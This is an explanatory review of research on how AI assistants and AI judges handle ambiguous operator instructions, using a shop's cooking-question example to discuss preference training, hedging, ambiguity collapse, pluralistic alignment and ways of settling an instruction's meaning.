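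In all these tests, the person in the conversation knows what the ambiguous words mean. The user who asked why "it" can fly, for example, knows whether "it" was the owl. But the shop's customer doesn't know whether the owner wanted the assistant to answer cooking questions, so asking the customer wouldn't help. Giving both possible answers doesn't work either, because any reply that includes the rice advice breaks the instruction if it is read literally. The assistant can admit its doubt about a restriction like this, but it still has to decide whether to give the advice.

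### What judges and raters reward

AI judges increasingly supply the preferences used to train assistants, so assistants can learn the judges' biases. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare response pairs that human raters had already compared in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and recorded how often it chose a winner rather than a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 73.1% | 64.6% |
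| Mostly rated as ties | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strongly contested | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge was about as decisive on strongly contested pairs as on those where people agreed. An assistant trained on its verdicts would be clearly trained to favor one response even where people were divided. These verdicts didn't come from combining several raters' votes, so aggregation can't explain the judge's decisiveness.

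The judge also consistently favored some ways of handling an unclear request over others. On a set of underspecified prompts, responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, Zhang and colleagues found six cases where one model asked a clarifying question and another answered directly. The model that asked lost in five of them, although if each outcome were equally likely, five or more losses would occur about 11% of the time.

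Training can lead an assistant to cover several readings instead of asking which one is meant, even if no rater prefers a hedged reply. Suppose a developer uses the judge's scores as rewards, and the assistant starts out equally likely to do either. If the penalty weight β is 1, the 1.54-point gap makes the assistant e^1.54, or 4.7, times as likely to cover several readings as to ask, so 82% of these replies cover several readings. With β at 0.5, that share rises to 96%. The judge scores the additional replies of this kind highly too, and questions become too rare for later rounds of training to reward them.

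Zhang and colleagues compared covering several readings only with asking for clarification, so we can't tell from their scores whether it would also beat committing to one. If the judge gave a 9 to a confident answer to the most likely reading, the same process would train the assistant to commit. Length could also explain part of the gap, since covering several readings takes more words and AI judges tend to favor longer responses.

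The judge's treatment of refusals suggests that it would choose P over L. When MultiPref's raters disagreed over whether the assistant should comply with a potentially harmful request, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When one of two refusals plainly said the assistant couldn't comply and the other didn't, the judge chose the other 71% of the time. L is a plain refusal. If the shop's assistant were trained on such verdicts, it might appear to read instructions for their purpose when it had only learned that refusals score badly. However, a judge that could see the shop's instruction might be more likely to accept a refusal.

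People don't always rate clarifying questions as poorly as the AI judge does. In *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), three annotators considered each of 100 ambiguous questions. They chose between getting answers to every interpretation and answering a clarifying question to get only the answer they needed. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the full set of answers in 33%. These annotators judged a complete exchange, while an AI judge that scores a single reply evaluates the extra step without the answer that follows it.

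Ordinary preference data has the same limitation, whether the raters are people or AI models. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) addresses it by showing annotators the answer that follows each clarification. They then choose between asking and answering directly, based on which leads to the interpretation they had in mind. When annotators read a request differently, they can still all prefer a clarifying question, because it can lead each of them to the right answer. A majority vote on the first reply would favor the more common reading.

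The evidence that raters penalize expressed uncertainty is weaker. Shaikh and colleagues trained a Mistral model in stages and had each version write a supporter's next message in conversations about emotional problems. As preference training continued, the model got worse at asking clarifying questions where human supporters had asked them. Supervised fine-tuning did not have this effect. The model's questions became slightly more common during preference training, rising from 0.5% to 0.9% of messages, compared with 3.1% for people. The model's figures are imprecise, but they suggest that preference training affected the timing of its questions more than their number.

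In the preference data for that experiment, questions were less common in preferred responses (13.8%) than in rejected ones (18.4%). But these preferences came from an AI model, in the same dataset that Zephyr used, and the count included questions of every kind. Shaikh and colleagues also examined models trained on human feedback. The combined rate of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgments in those models fell by an average of 7% or 12%, depending on the training method. Acknowledgments don't express doubt, so this is only weak evidence that human raters dislike uncertainty. In its guidelines for HelpSteer3, NVIDIA even told raters to favor responses that address uncertainty.

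Preference training can also make an assistant hedge more. Ellinger and Groh took Llama-3.1-8B, which gave a plain answer to about 92% of their ambiguous questions, and trained it on 1,388 pairs of responses. The preferred response in each pair mentioned every object that fit the question and no others, and the rejected one was a mistake by the original model. All the training questions were about flying, but the effect carried over to questions about things that were sweet, hot or loud. On these, 60% of the new model's responses asked for clarification, 36% expressed doubt and only 4% gave a plain answer. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, achieved a similar change by rewarding a model for covering the valid readings of ambiguous requests and penalizing needless alternatives on clear ones.

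Ellinger and Groh's result supports one step of the theory, that an assistant will hedge if the preference labels favor hedged responses. It doesn't test the earlier step, in which disagreement among raters produces such labels, because the researchers chose the preferred responses by a fixed rule. To test that step, someone would need to collect conflicting judgments about instructions like the shop's, combine them once by majority vote and once by averaging, and train an otherwise identical assistant on each resulting set of labels.

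### Split-the-difference responses

Direct evidence on responses that split the difference between two readings is scarce. The tests by Su and Cardie and by Ellinger and Groh have no category for them, so the shop's blended reply would count as an ordinary answer. The metaphors about time are weak evidence against blending, since the models produced a river or a weaver rather than something between the two. But that result concerns popular images, and the models had no conflicting instructions to follow.

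Averaging raters' scores is also no reason to expect a blend of the responses they prefer. If an assistant is 60% likely to write P and 40% likely to write L, a customer receives one or the other. Blends become common only if the assistant already writes them sometimes and the reward model scores them well. Researchers could check for this by asking literal and purposive raters separately how fully each of an assistant's replies satisfies their reading. A blend would get middling marks from both groups, and an openly hedged reply might get better ones.

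### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that committing to one interpretation can be harmful. They use *ambiguity collapse* to mean that a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the process by which people would normally debate its meaning. One of their examples is an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A judge asked ChatGPT, which answered that it could. A judge would ordinarily compare the competing definitions and justify a choice that others could then challenge, but the chatbot's answer looked like a simple fact about English.

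The argument is conceptual, and its examples show that such harms can occur but don't measure how common they are. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose a single interpretation to be useful. They object only when the choice causes harm, such as by hiding reasonable alternatives from the user. A shop's assistant, for example, would be of little use if it discussed the meaning of "our products" with every customer. The definition also excludes terms with one clearly correct sense. If the owner had a definite rule about cooking questions in mind, an assistant that guessed wrong would just have made a mistake. The argument is stronger if the owner never considered the matter, because the assistant then sets the shop's policy without telling anyone.

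Gur-Arieh et al. apply the same reasoning to AI judges. He et al. had treated the judges' disagreement over principles such as benefiting humanity as a problem to reduce. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that reasonable people also disagree about such principles, so perfect agreement among the judges would only hide that a choice had been made. This argument is persuasive for broad moral principles but less so for a shop's instruction, since the owner has the authority to say what it means.

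They attribute ambiguity collapse to several causes, and combining raters' labels isn't prominent among them. They state that training penalizes hedging, but cite other research for this instead of testing it. They also blame the systems around the model. A content filter that accepts only "allowed" or "banned" forces the model to choose one, regardless of how the developer trained it.

Developers' policies may have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues report that many systems, such as Claude and GPT, are instructed not to answer only one interpretation of an unclear prompt. For this they cite the original constitutional AI and GPT-3 papers, which are poor evidence of current policy. If a developer does give this instruction, a hedged reply to the rice question may reflect it, even if every rater preferred a direct answer.

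## Tests of pluralistic alternatives

Developers can train or design AI systems to preserve several legitimate views, an approach called *pluralistic alignment*, instead of reducing raters' conflicting judgments to one verdict or score. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds. A model with *Overton pluralism* presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a society finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large share of people would agree with it. A model with *steerable pluralism* faithfully follows whichever perspective someone specifies. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

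When a customer asks how to stop rice sticking, an Overton-pluralistic assistant would give the hedged version of M, which covers both readings. A steerable assistant would give P if the shop told it to follow the instruction's purpose, and L if the shop told it to follow the literal wording. If raters split 60 to 40 in favor of P, a distributional assistant would give P to 60% of customers and L to the other 40%.

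If replies varied like this, two customers with the same question would get different treatment 48% of the time. Varying replies would also cause more mistakes. If 60% of shops with this instruction welcome cooking questions, an assistant that always gives P does what the shop wants in 60% of cases, compared with 52% for one that varies its replies. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for tasks like simulating a population's survey answers, but acknowledge that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs tight control.

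Overton pluralism can create false balance by giving a fringe view as much space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models struggle to do this. Knowing how raters voted would also be of little use to the shop's customer, who just wants to cook rice.

### Covering several viewpoints in one response

Ordinary training may already push assistants toward Overton pluralism. Researchers find that repeated samples from a model vary less after training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of this loss of variety to two changes. Trained models drop irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and they write longer responses that combine what the model would have spread over several samples before training. The AI judge that preferred replies covering several readings would reward these longer responses.

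Even so, finished assistants leave out most viewpoints on contested questions. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 people who, as a group, matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects like gun control and family life, then rated from 1 to 5 how well responses from eight models represented their view. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. A response counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

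On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints on each question. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give 16.9%, so the models typically covered about two out of six. Of all the viewpoints, 68.7% were covered by at least one of the eight models. Giving larger groups more weight raised the average to 48%, still below the 52.4% that a model would get by covering only the largest group on every question. Part of the shortfall may be noise, since each question had only about 60 participants spread over several groups.

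In this benchmark, people judge whether a response represents their perspective, so a high score would not show that an assistant handles operators' instructions well. A rater who reads the instruction literally might agree that the hedged reply to the rice question represents that reading, and still object that it includes cooking advice.

Training can raise coverage considerably. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models with

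R = α₁ · coverage + α₂ · uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference viewpoints that the response matches, and uniqueness is the share of the response's viewpoints that remain after merging near-duplicates. The format term, which is at most 0.2, rewards a fixed layout. Before training, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 16.6 on an automatic test of coverage, and 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives. After training, it averaged 46.7 without that request.

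The reference viewpoints came from a dataset in which an AI model wrote them and people reviewed them. Fu and colleagues then had a language model add more until every situation had at least five. The reward does not discourage distinct viewpoints that nobody holds, so a model trained this way might look for five readings of an instruction that has two. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) recommend pairing coverage with *validity*, the share of a response's viewpoints that people support. If a reply to the rice question gave the literal and purposive readings plus three invented ones, its coverage would be 100% and its validity 40%.

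*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's comments into separate claims and checks how many of them a model's response covers. Models covered fewer claims when the user had stated a belief. A customer who writes "I assume you can help with cooking" might therefore get P, while one who asks neutrally might get a hedged reply.

### Inferring the intent before judging the response

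An assistant that follows whichever reading the shop specifies needs a reward model whose judgments change with the reading. Pitis and colleagues built reward models for this purpose, starting from their account of raters who guess at the intent behind a prompt. In this *intent-utility formalism*, u(i, y) is the value of response *y* to someone with intent *i*, and extra information, or *context*, narrows the intent down. If p(z|x) is the probability of context *z* given the prompt *x*, the value of a response is its average over contexts:

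u(x, y) = Σ p(z|x) · u((x, z), y).

For the shop, *z* could be either "cooking questions are welcome" or "cooking questions are unwelcome". A reward model can then make two kinds of error. It can misjudge the responses within a context, or it can misjudge how likely each context is. With Δ again as the true difference in value between two responses, hats for the model's estimates, and Δ_z for the difference in context *z*, Pitis and colleagues prove that

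|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z|x) · |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| · |p(z|x) − p̂(z|x)|.

The discussion of voting used a special case of this bound, with a single known intent. As an example of the general bound, suppose cooking questions are welcome with probability 0.6. P is 2 points better than L if they are welcome and 2 points worse if they aren't, so P is truly 0.4 points better on average. The model estimates the first difference at 1.5 points and the second correctly, but it estimates the probability of a welcome at only 0.3. It therefore rates P 0.95 points worse than L, an error of 1.35 points. The first sum in the formula is 0.3 and the second is 1.05, so most of the error comes from misestimating how likely shops are to welcome cooking questions.

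More detailed contexts make responses easier to judge, but the contexts themselves are harder to infer. With no context, the model has to judge the responses without help. With a context as specific as "the preferred response is P", judging them is trivial, but inferring that context is as hard as choosing the response. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that useful contexts lie in between, especially if one context settles many comparisons. A shop's statement about cooking would do this, because it applies to rice, pasta and eggs.

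The researchers tested context-specific judgment on *preference-reversal datasets*, in which each pair of responses appears with two contexts that call for opposite choices. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay covers nutrition and history if it is for a nutrition class, and economics if it is for a business competition. A model that ignores the context can't do better than chance. The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples, using different prompts for training and testing.

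The table gives the accuracy of that model and three others. In the last column, the context is a system prompt, the kind of standing instruction an operator writes.

| Model | Short criteria | Scenarios | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested, without context | 49–52% | 49–52% | 50–57% |
| Original 7B reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| The same model after training on context | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
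| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |

System prompts were the hardest context for every model in the table. This may be partly because other researchers had built that dataset for a different purpose, so some of its pairs may have no clear winner. But models also sometimes failed to follow clear contexts. When Pitis and colleagues told the models to reward bad responses, GPT-4 Turbo still chose the response that people had preferred in 39.3% of real chatbot comparisons, and the original reward model did so in 64.8%. If the models had simply reversed their usual choices, the figures would have been about 28% and 22%. A reward model that fails in this way could continue to favor P after the shop had ruled out cooking advice.

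Context helped less when it had to be inferred. On the same chatbot comparisons, a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and responses raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also told which response the person had chosen, accuracy reached 90.9%, but a context inferred this way can reveal that choice to the trained model.

Earlier choices may be a better clue to what someone wants. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo make choices in character. Without a profile, the trained model matched 52.8% of those choices. It matched 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. A shop's owner could judge a few dozen sample replies when setting up the assistant, though real owners may be less consistent than GPT-4 playing a character.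 GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the preference-reversal datasets. The only human check covered 100 samples of each version, and people agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels.

### Modeling raters, juries and groups

Another way to preserve disagreement is to predict each rater's judgment separately. In one common design that Xu and Jurgens describe, the model represents the item and the rater as two lists of numbers and predicts the rater's label from both. If a rater's votes show that they tend to read instructions literally, the model can predict that they would vote for L on an instruction they have never seen. *Jury Learning*, a method from 2022, also lets the developer choose who sits on a jury, and the model predicts how each juror would vote.

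If the developer seats eight purposive jurors and four literal ones, P beats L, and reversing the numbers reverses the result. The jury therefore shows which reading the developer chose but doesn't justify the choice. Giving every perspective an equal number of seats doesn't avoid the choice, because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, splitting one perspective into two then increases its influence. If the developer split the purposive raters into those who think of the customer and those who think of the shop, the purposive side would hold two-thirds of the seats.

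Xu and Jurgens surveyed more than 110 works and found that the most successful models let raters differ while sharing information across them. But they also report that people contradicted their own earlier labels about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a model of a rater may be fitting an unstable target. They add that researchers have done little to model disagreement caused by a task's wording, the kind the shop's instruction creates.

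A developer who has grouped the raters could train the assistant for whichever group ends up worst off, as *MaxMin-RLHF* does. With a reward r_g for each group *g*, the aim is to find the assistant that achieves

max min E[r_g(x, y)],

where the minimum is over groups and the maximum is over possible assistants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that its evaluation didn't directly test whether responses represent more viewpoints. The two aims can come apart, since protecting the worst-off camp can favor a split-the-difference reply that states neither reading.

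The method's usefulness also depends on who is in the groups. Protecting literal raters from disappointment doesn't help the shop, because those raters don't own it. The method makes more sense if the groups are operators, divided by whether they mean their instructions strictly. The assistant would then limit the harm to either kind of operator when it can't tell which one it is working for.

A *calibrated set of reward models* has weights that reproduce the raters' split. For the shop, one model could rank P, M, L with a weight of 60%, and another could rank L, M, P with a weight of 40%. The set would then split 60 to 40 on every pair of responses. A distributional reward model can also represent this split, but a set preserves each reading's ranking. The developer still needs a rule for using the set. Averaging the models' scores leaves one number per response, and choosing a model at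 random for each conversation makes the assistant inconsistent. Letting the operator choose a model makes the assistant steerable.

A model can be calibrated over a whole population and still be badly wrong about groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall share of 50%. Similarly, a set of reward models could match raters' votes across all shops while favoring refusals for shops that welcome cooking questions and advice for shops that don't. Nobody appears to have tested calibrated sets of reward models on conflicting readings of an instruction.

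Collecting enough votes to fit any of these models is expensive, so a developer might have AI models play different raters instead. These simulated raters could help the developer find an ambiguity in the shop's instruction, but they are poor evidence for a 60 to 40 split. Xu and Jurgens report that such simulations are sensitive to the prompt and the choice of model, and that descriptions of a person explain little of the variation in real people's labels. Wu and Bodhwani add that inventing many distinct characters doesn't show how common their views are.

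### Settling the reading in writing

A developer can try to remove the cause of the disagreement instead of preserving it. He and colleagues tried this in two ways. They first told AI judges how to read a rule, using 12 strategies adapted from legal interpretation. On each of the five most divisive rules, the judges' disagreement was at its highest, or close to it, when they had no strategy to follow. Many different strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about desiring humanity's benefit. Telling judges to follow a rule's purpose may do little to reduce disagreement if they disagree about what the purpose is.

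The second method was to rewrite the rule. One language model proposed revisions, and another judged conversations under each revision using 12 different interpretive strategies. In the simpler version, the first model wrote ten revisions per round, and the researchers kept the one that caused the least disagreement, stopping when the improvement became negligible. In the other version, they trained the first model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for increasing agreement and for changing few characters. The table shows the best revisions in shortened form, with the average entropy of the verdicts on 5,000 new conversations.

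| Original rule for a response | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
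| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

With yes-or-no verdicts, one dissenter among the 12 interpreters in every conversation would produce an average entropy of 0.413. The average would be 0.033 if only about 8% of conversations had a single dissenter and the rest were unanimous. But all 12 interpreters were the same model given different prompts, so this experiment measured only simulated disagreement.

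Most of the seven people who checked these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but three of the five revisions turn a duty to do something into a ban on doing the opposite. For example, an explanation of a spreadsheet formula doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly complies with a ban on promoting torture. The revisions may have produced much of the new agreement by making the rules irrelevant to ordinary conversations.

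He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a revision matches what the rule's author intended. Rewarding small edits offers limited protection against this. Adding "or cooking" to the shop's instruction is a small change, and so is adding "but not cooking". Either would bring the judges closer to agreement on the rice question, but only the owner can say which is correct.

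A much longer definition can settle many such cases at once. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) describes detailed definitions written at Cisco for three categories of harmful content. The one for harassment has more than 300 lines of required elements, exceptions and worked examples. AI models from different companies apply a draft to real conversations. When the models disagree, the team treats the disagreement as a sign of a gap in the definition and adds a ruling instead of taking a vote. On conversations the team had not used for drafting, the definitions greatly reduced disagreement about whether a user intended harm. All figures in the table are per 1,000 conversations.

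| Category | Two AI judges disagreed, paragraph definition | Two AI judges disagreed, detailed document | Three people not unanimous, detailed document | Three AI judges not unanimous, detailed document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The first two columns compare GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary chats, while the last two use a set of 392 mostly harmful requests, so the two pairs of columns aren't comparable. The largest reduction, by a factor of 57, was between Opus and a smaller version of GPT-5.4 on harassment. The judges already agreed on more than 97% of ordinary chats under the short definition because most chats are obviously harmless, but a shop's customers might ask borderline questions far more often.

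People had more trouble with the documents than the AI judges did, though the gap varied from about two conversations on harassment to about 85 on non-violent crime. Some people filed a conversation under a neighboring category, and others reacted to alarming words without working through the exceptions. The study didn't measure people's agreement under the short definitions, so it can't show whether the extra detail helped them. Agreement among AI judges also doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share the same errors, as Kohli's panel showed.

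Detailed documents also left some conflicts unresolved. The three most capable judges still disagreed 191 times on ordinary chats, and in most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda checked, each judge could cite a different provision. A shop is unlikely to write 300 lines about cookware, but its developer could give sample questions to several AI judges before launch and show the owner only the ones they disagree on. The rice question would probably be among them, and the owner could settle it in a sentence.

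### The operator's authority

A serious objection to using pluralistic methods here is that the shop wrote the instruction, and its owner can easily be asked what it meant. Researchers developed these methods mainly for disagreements about values, such as those over gun control, where no one has the authority to declare one view correct. If the shop meant to exclude cooking, an assistant that also represents the purposive reading fails to follow a legitimate instruction, however many raters share that reading.

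This objection largely doesn't apply to steerable pluralism. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the approach to organizations and treats each organization's policy as the target. Shops can then have different rules, and each assistant follows only its own shop's. The paper also warns against judging success by outputs alone, because in one domain models reached similar accuracy although they followed the organization's decision process to very different degrees. An assistant that gives P to a shop that welcomes cooking questions may be following the shop's policy, or it may just tend not to refuse. Testing it with a shop that forbids cooking advice would distinguish the two.

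Often, though, the operator never settled the case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's explanation that rules fail to anticipate the future because rule-makers suffer from "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The shop's owner may not have foreseen that customers would ask about rice. The owner may also never have decided how much helping customers matters compared with the risk of giving bad advice. In that case, asking what the instruction meant prompts a new decision. A large company may not have a single aim if its sales team wants more help for customers and its lawyers want less.

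The owner is also usually absent when a customer at the stove needs an answer, so the assistant has to act before the owner can decide. This justifies planning for uncertainty, but raters' votes have no authority over the shop and are useful only as evidence of what the owner would probably decide. If the votes imply a 60% chance that the owner would welcome the question, P is a better choice than L unless unwanted advice would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A hedged reply that includes the advice carries much of the same risk as P.

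Courts face the same problem when existing rules don't decide a case. As Caputo describes it, judges weigh the competing interests and give reasons, and their decision guides later cases. An assistant could similarly make a provisional choice, record the question for the owner, and follow the owner's ruling from then on. The first few customers might get the wrong response, but the mistake would not become permanent.

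The usefulness of pluralistic methods depends on how often operators have no settled aim behind an instruction, which no one seems to have measured. Researchers could show operators the cases on which raters split, ask what the assistant should do, and ask again a few weeks later. Operators who gave the same answer both times probably had a settled aim that the instruction failed to express. If many changed their answers, better guesses about what they had meant would be of limited use.
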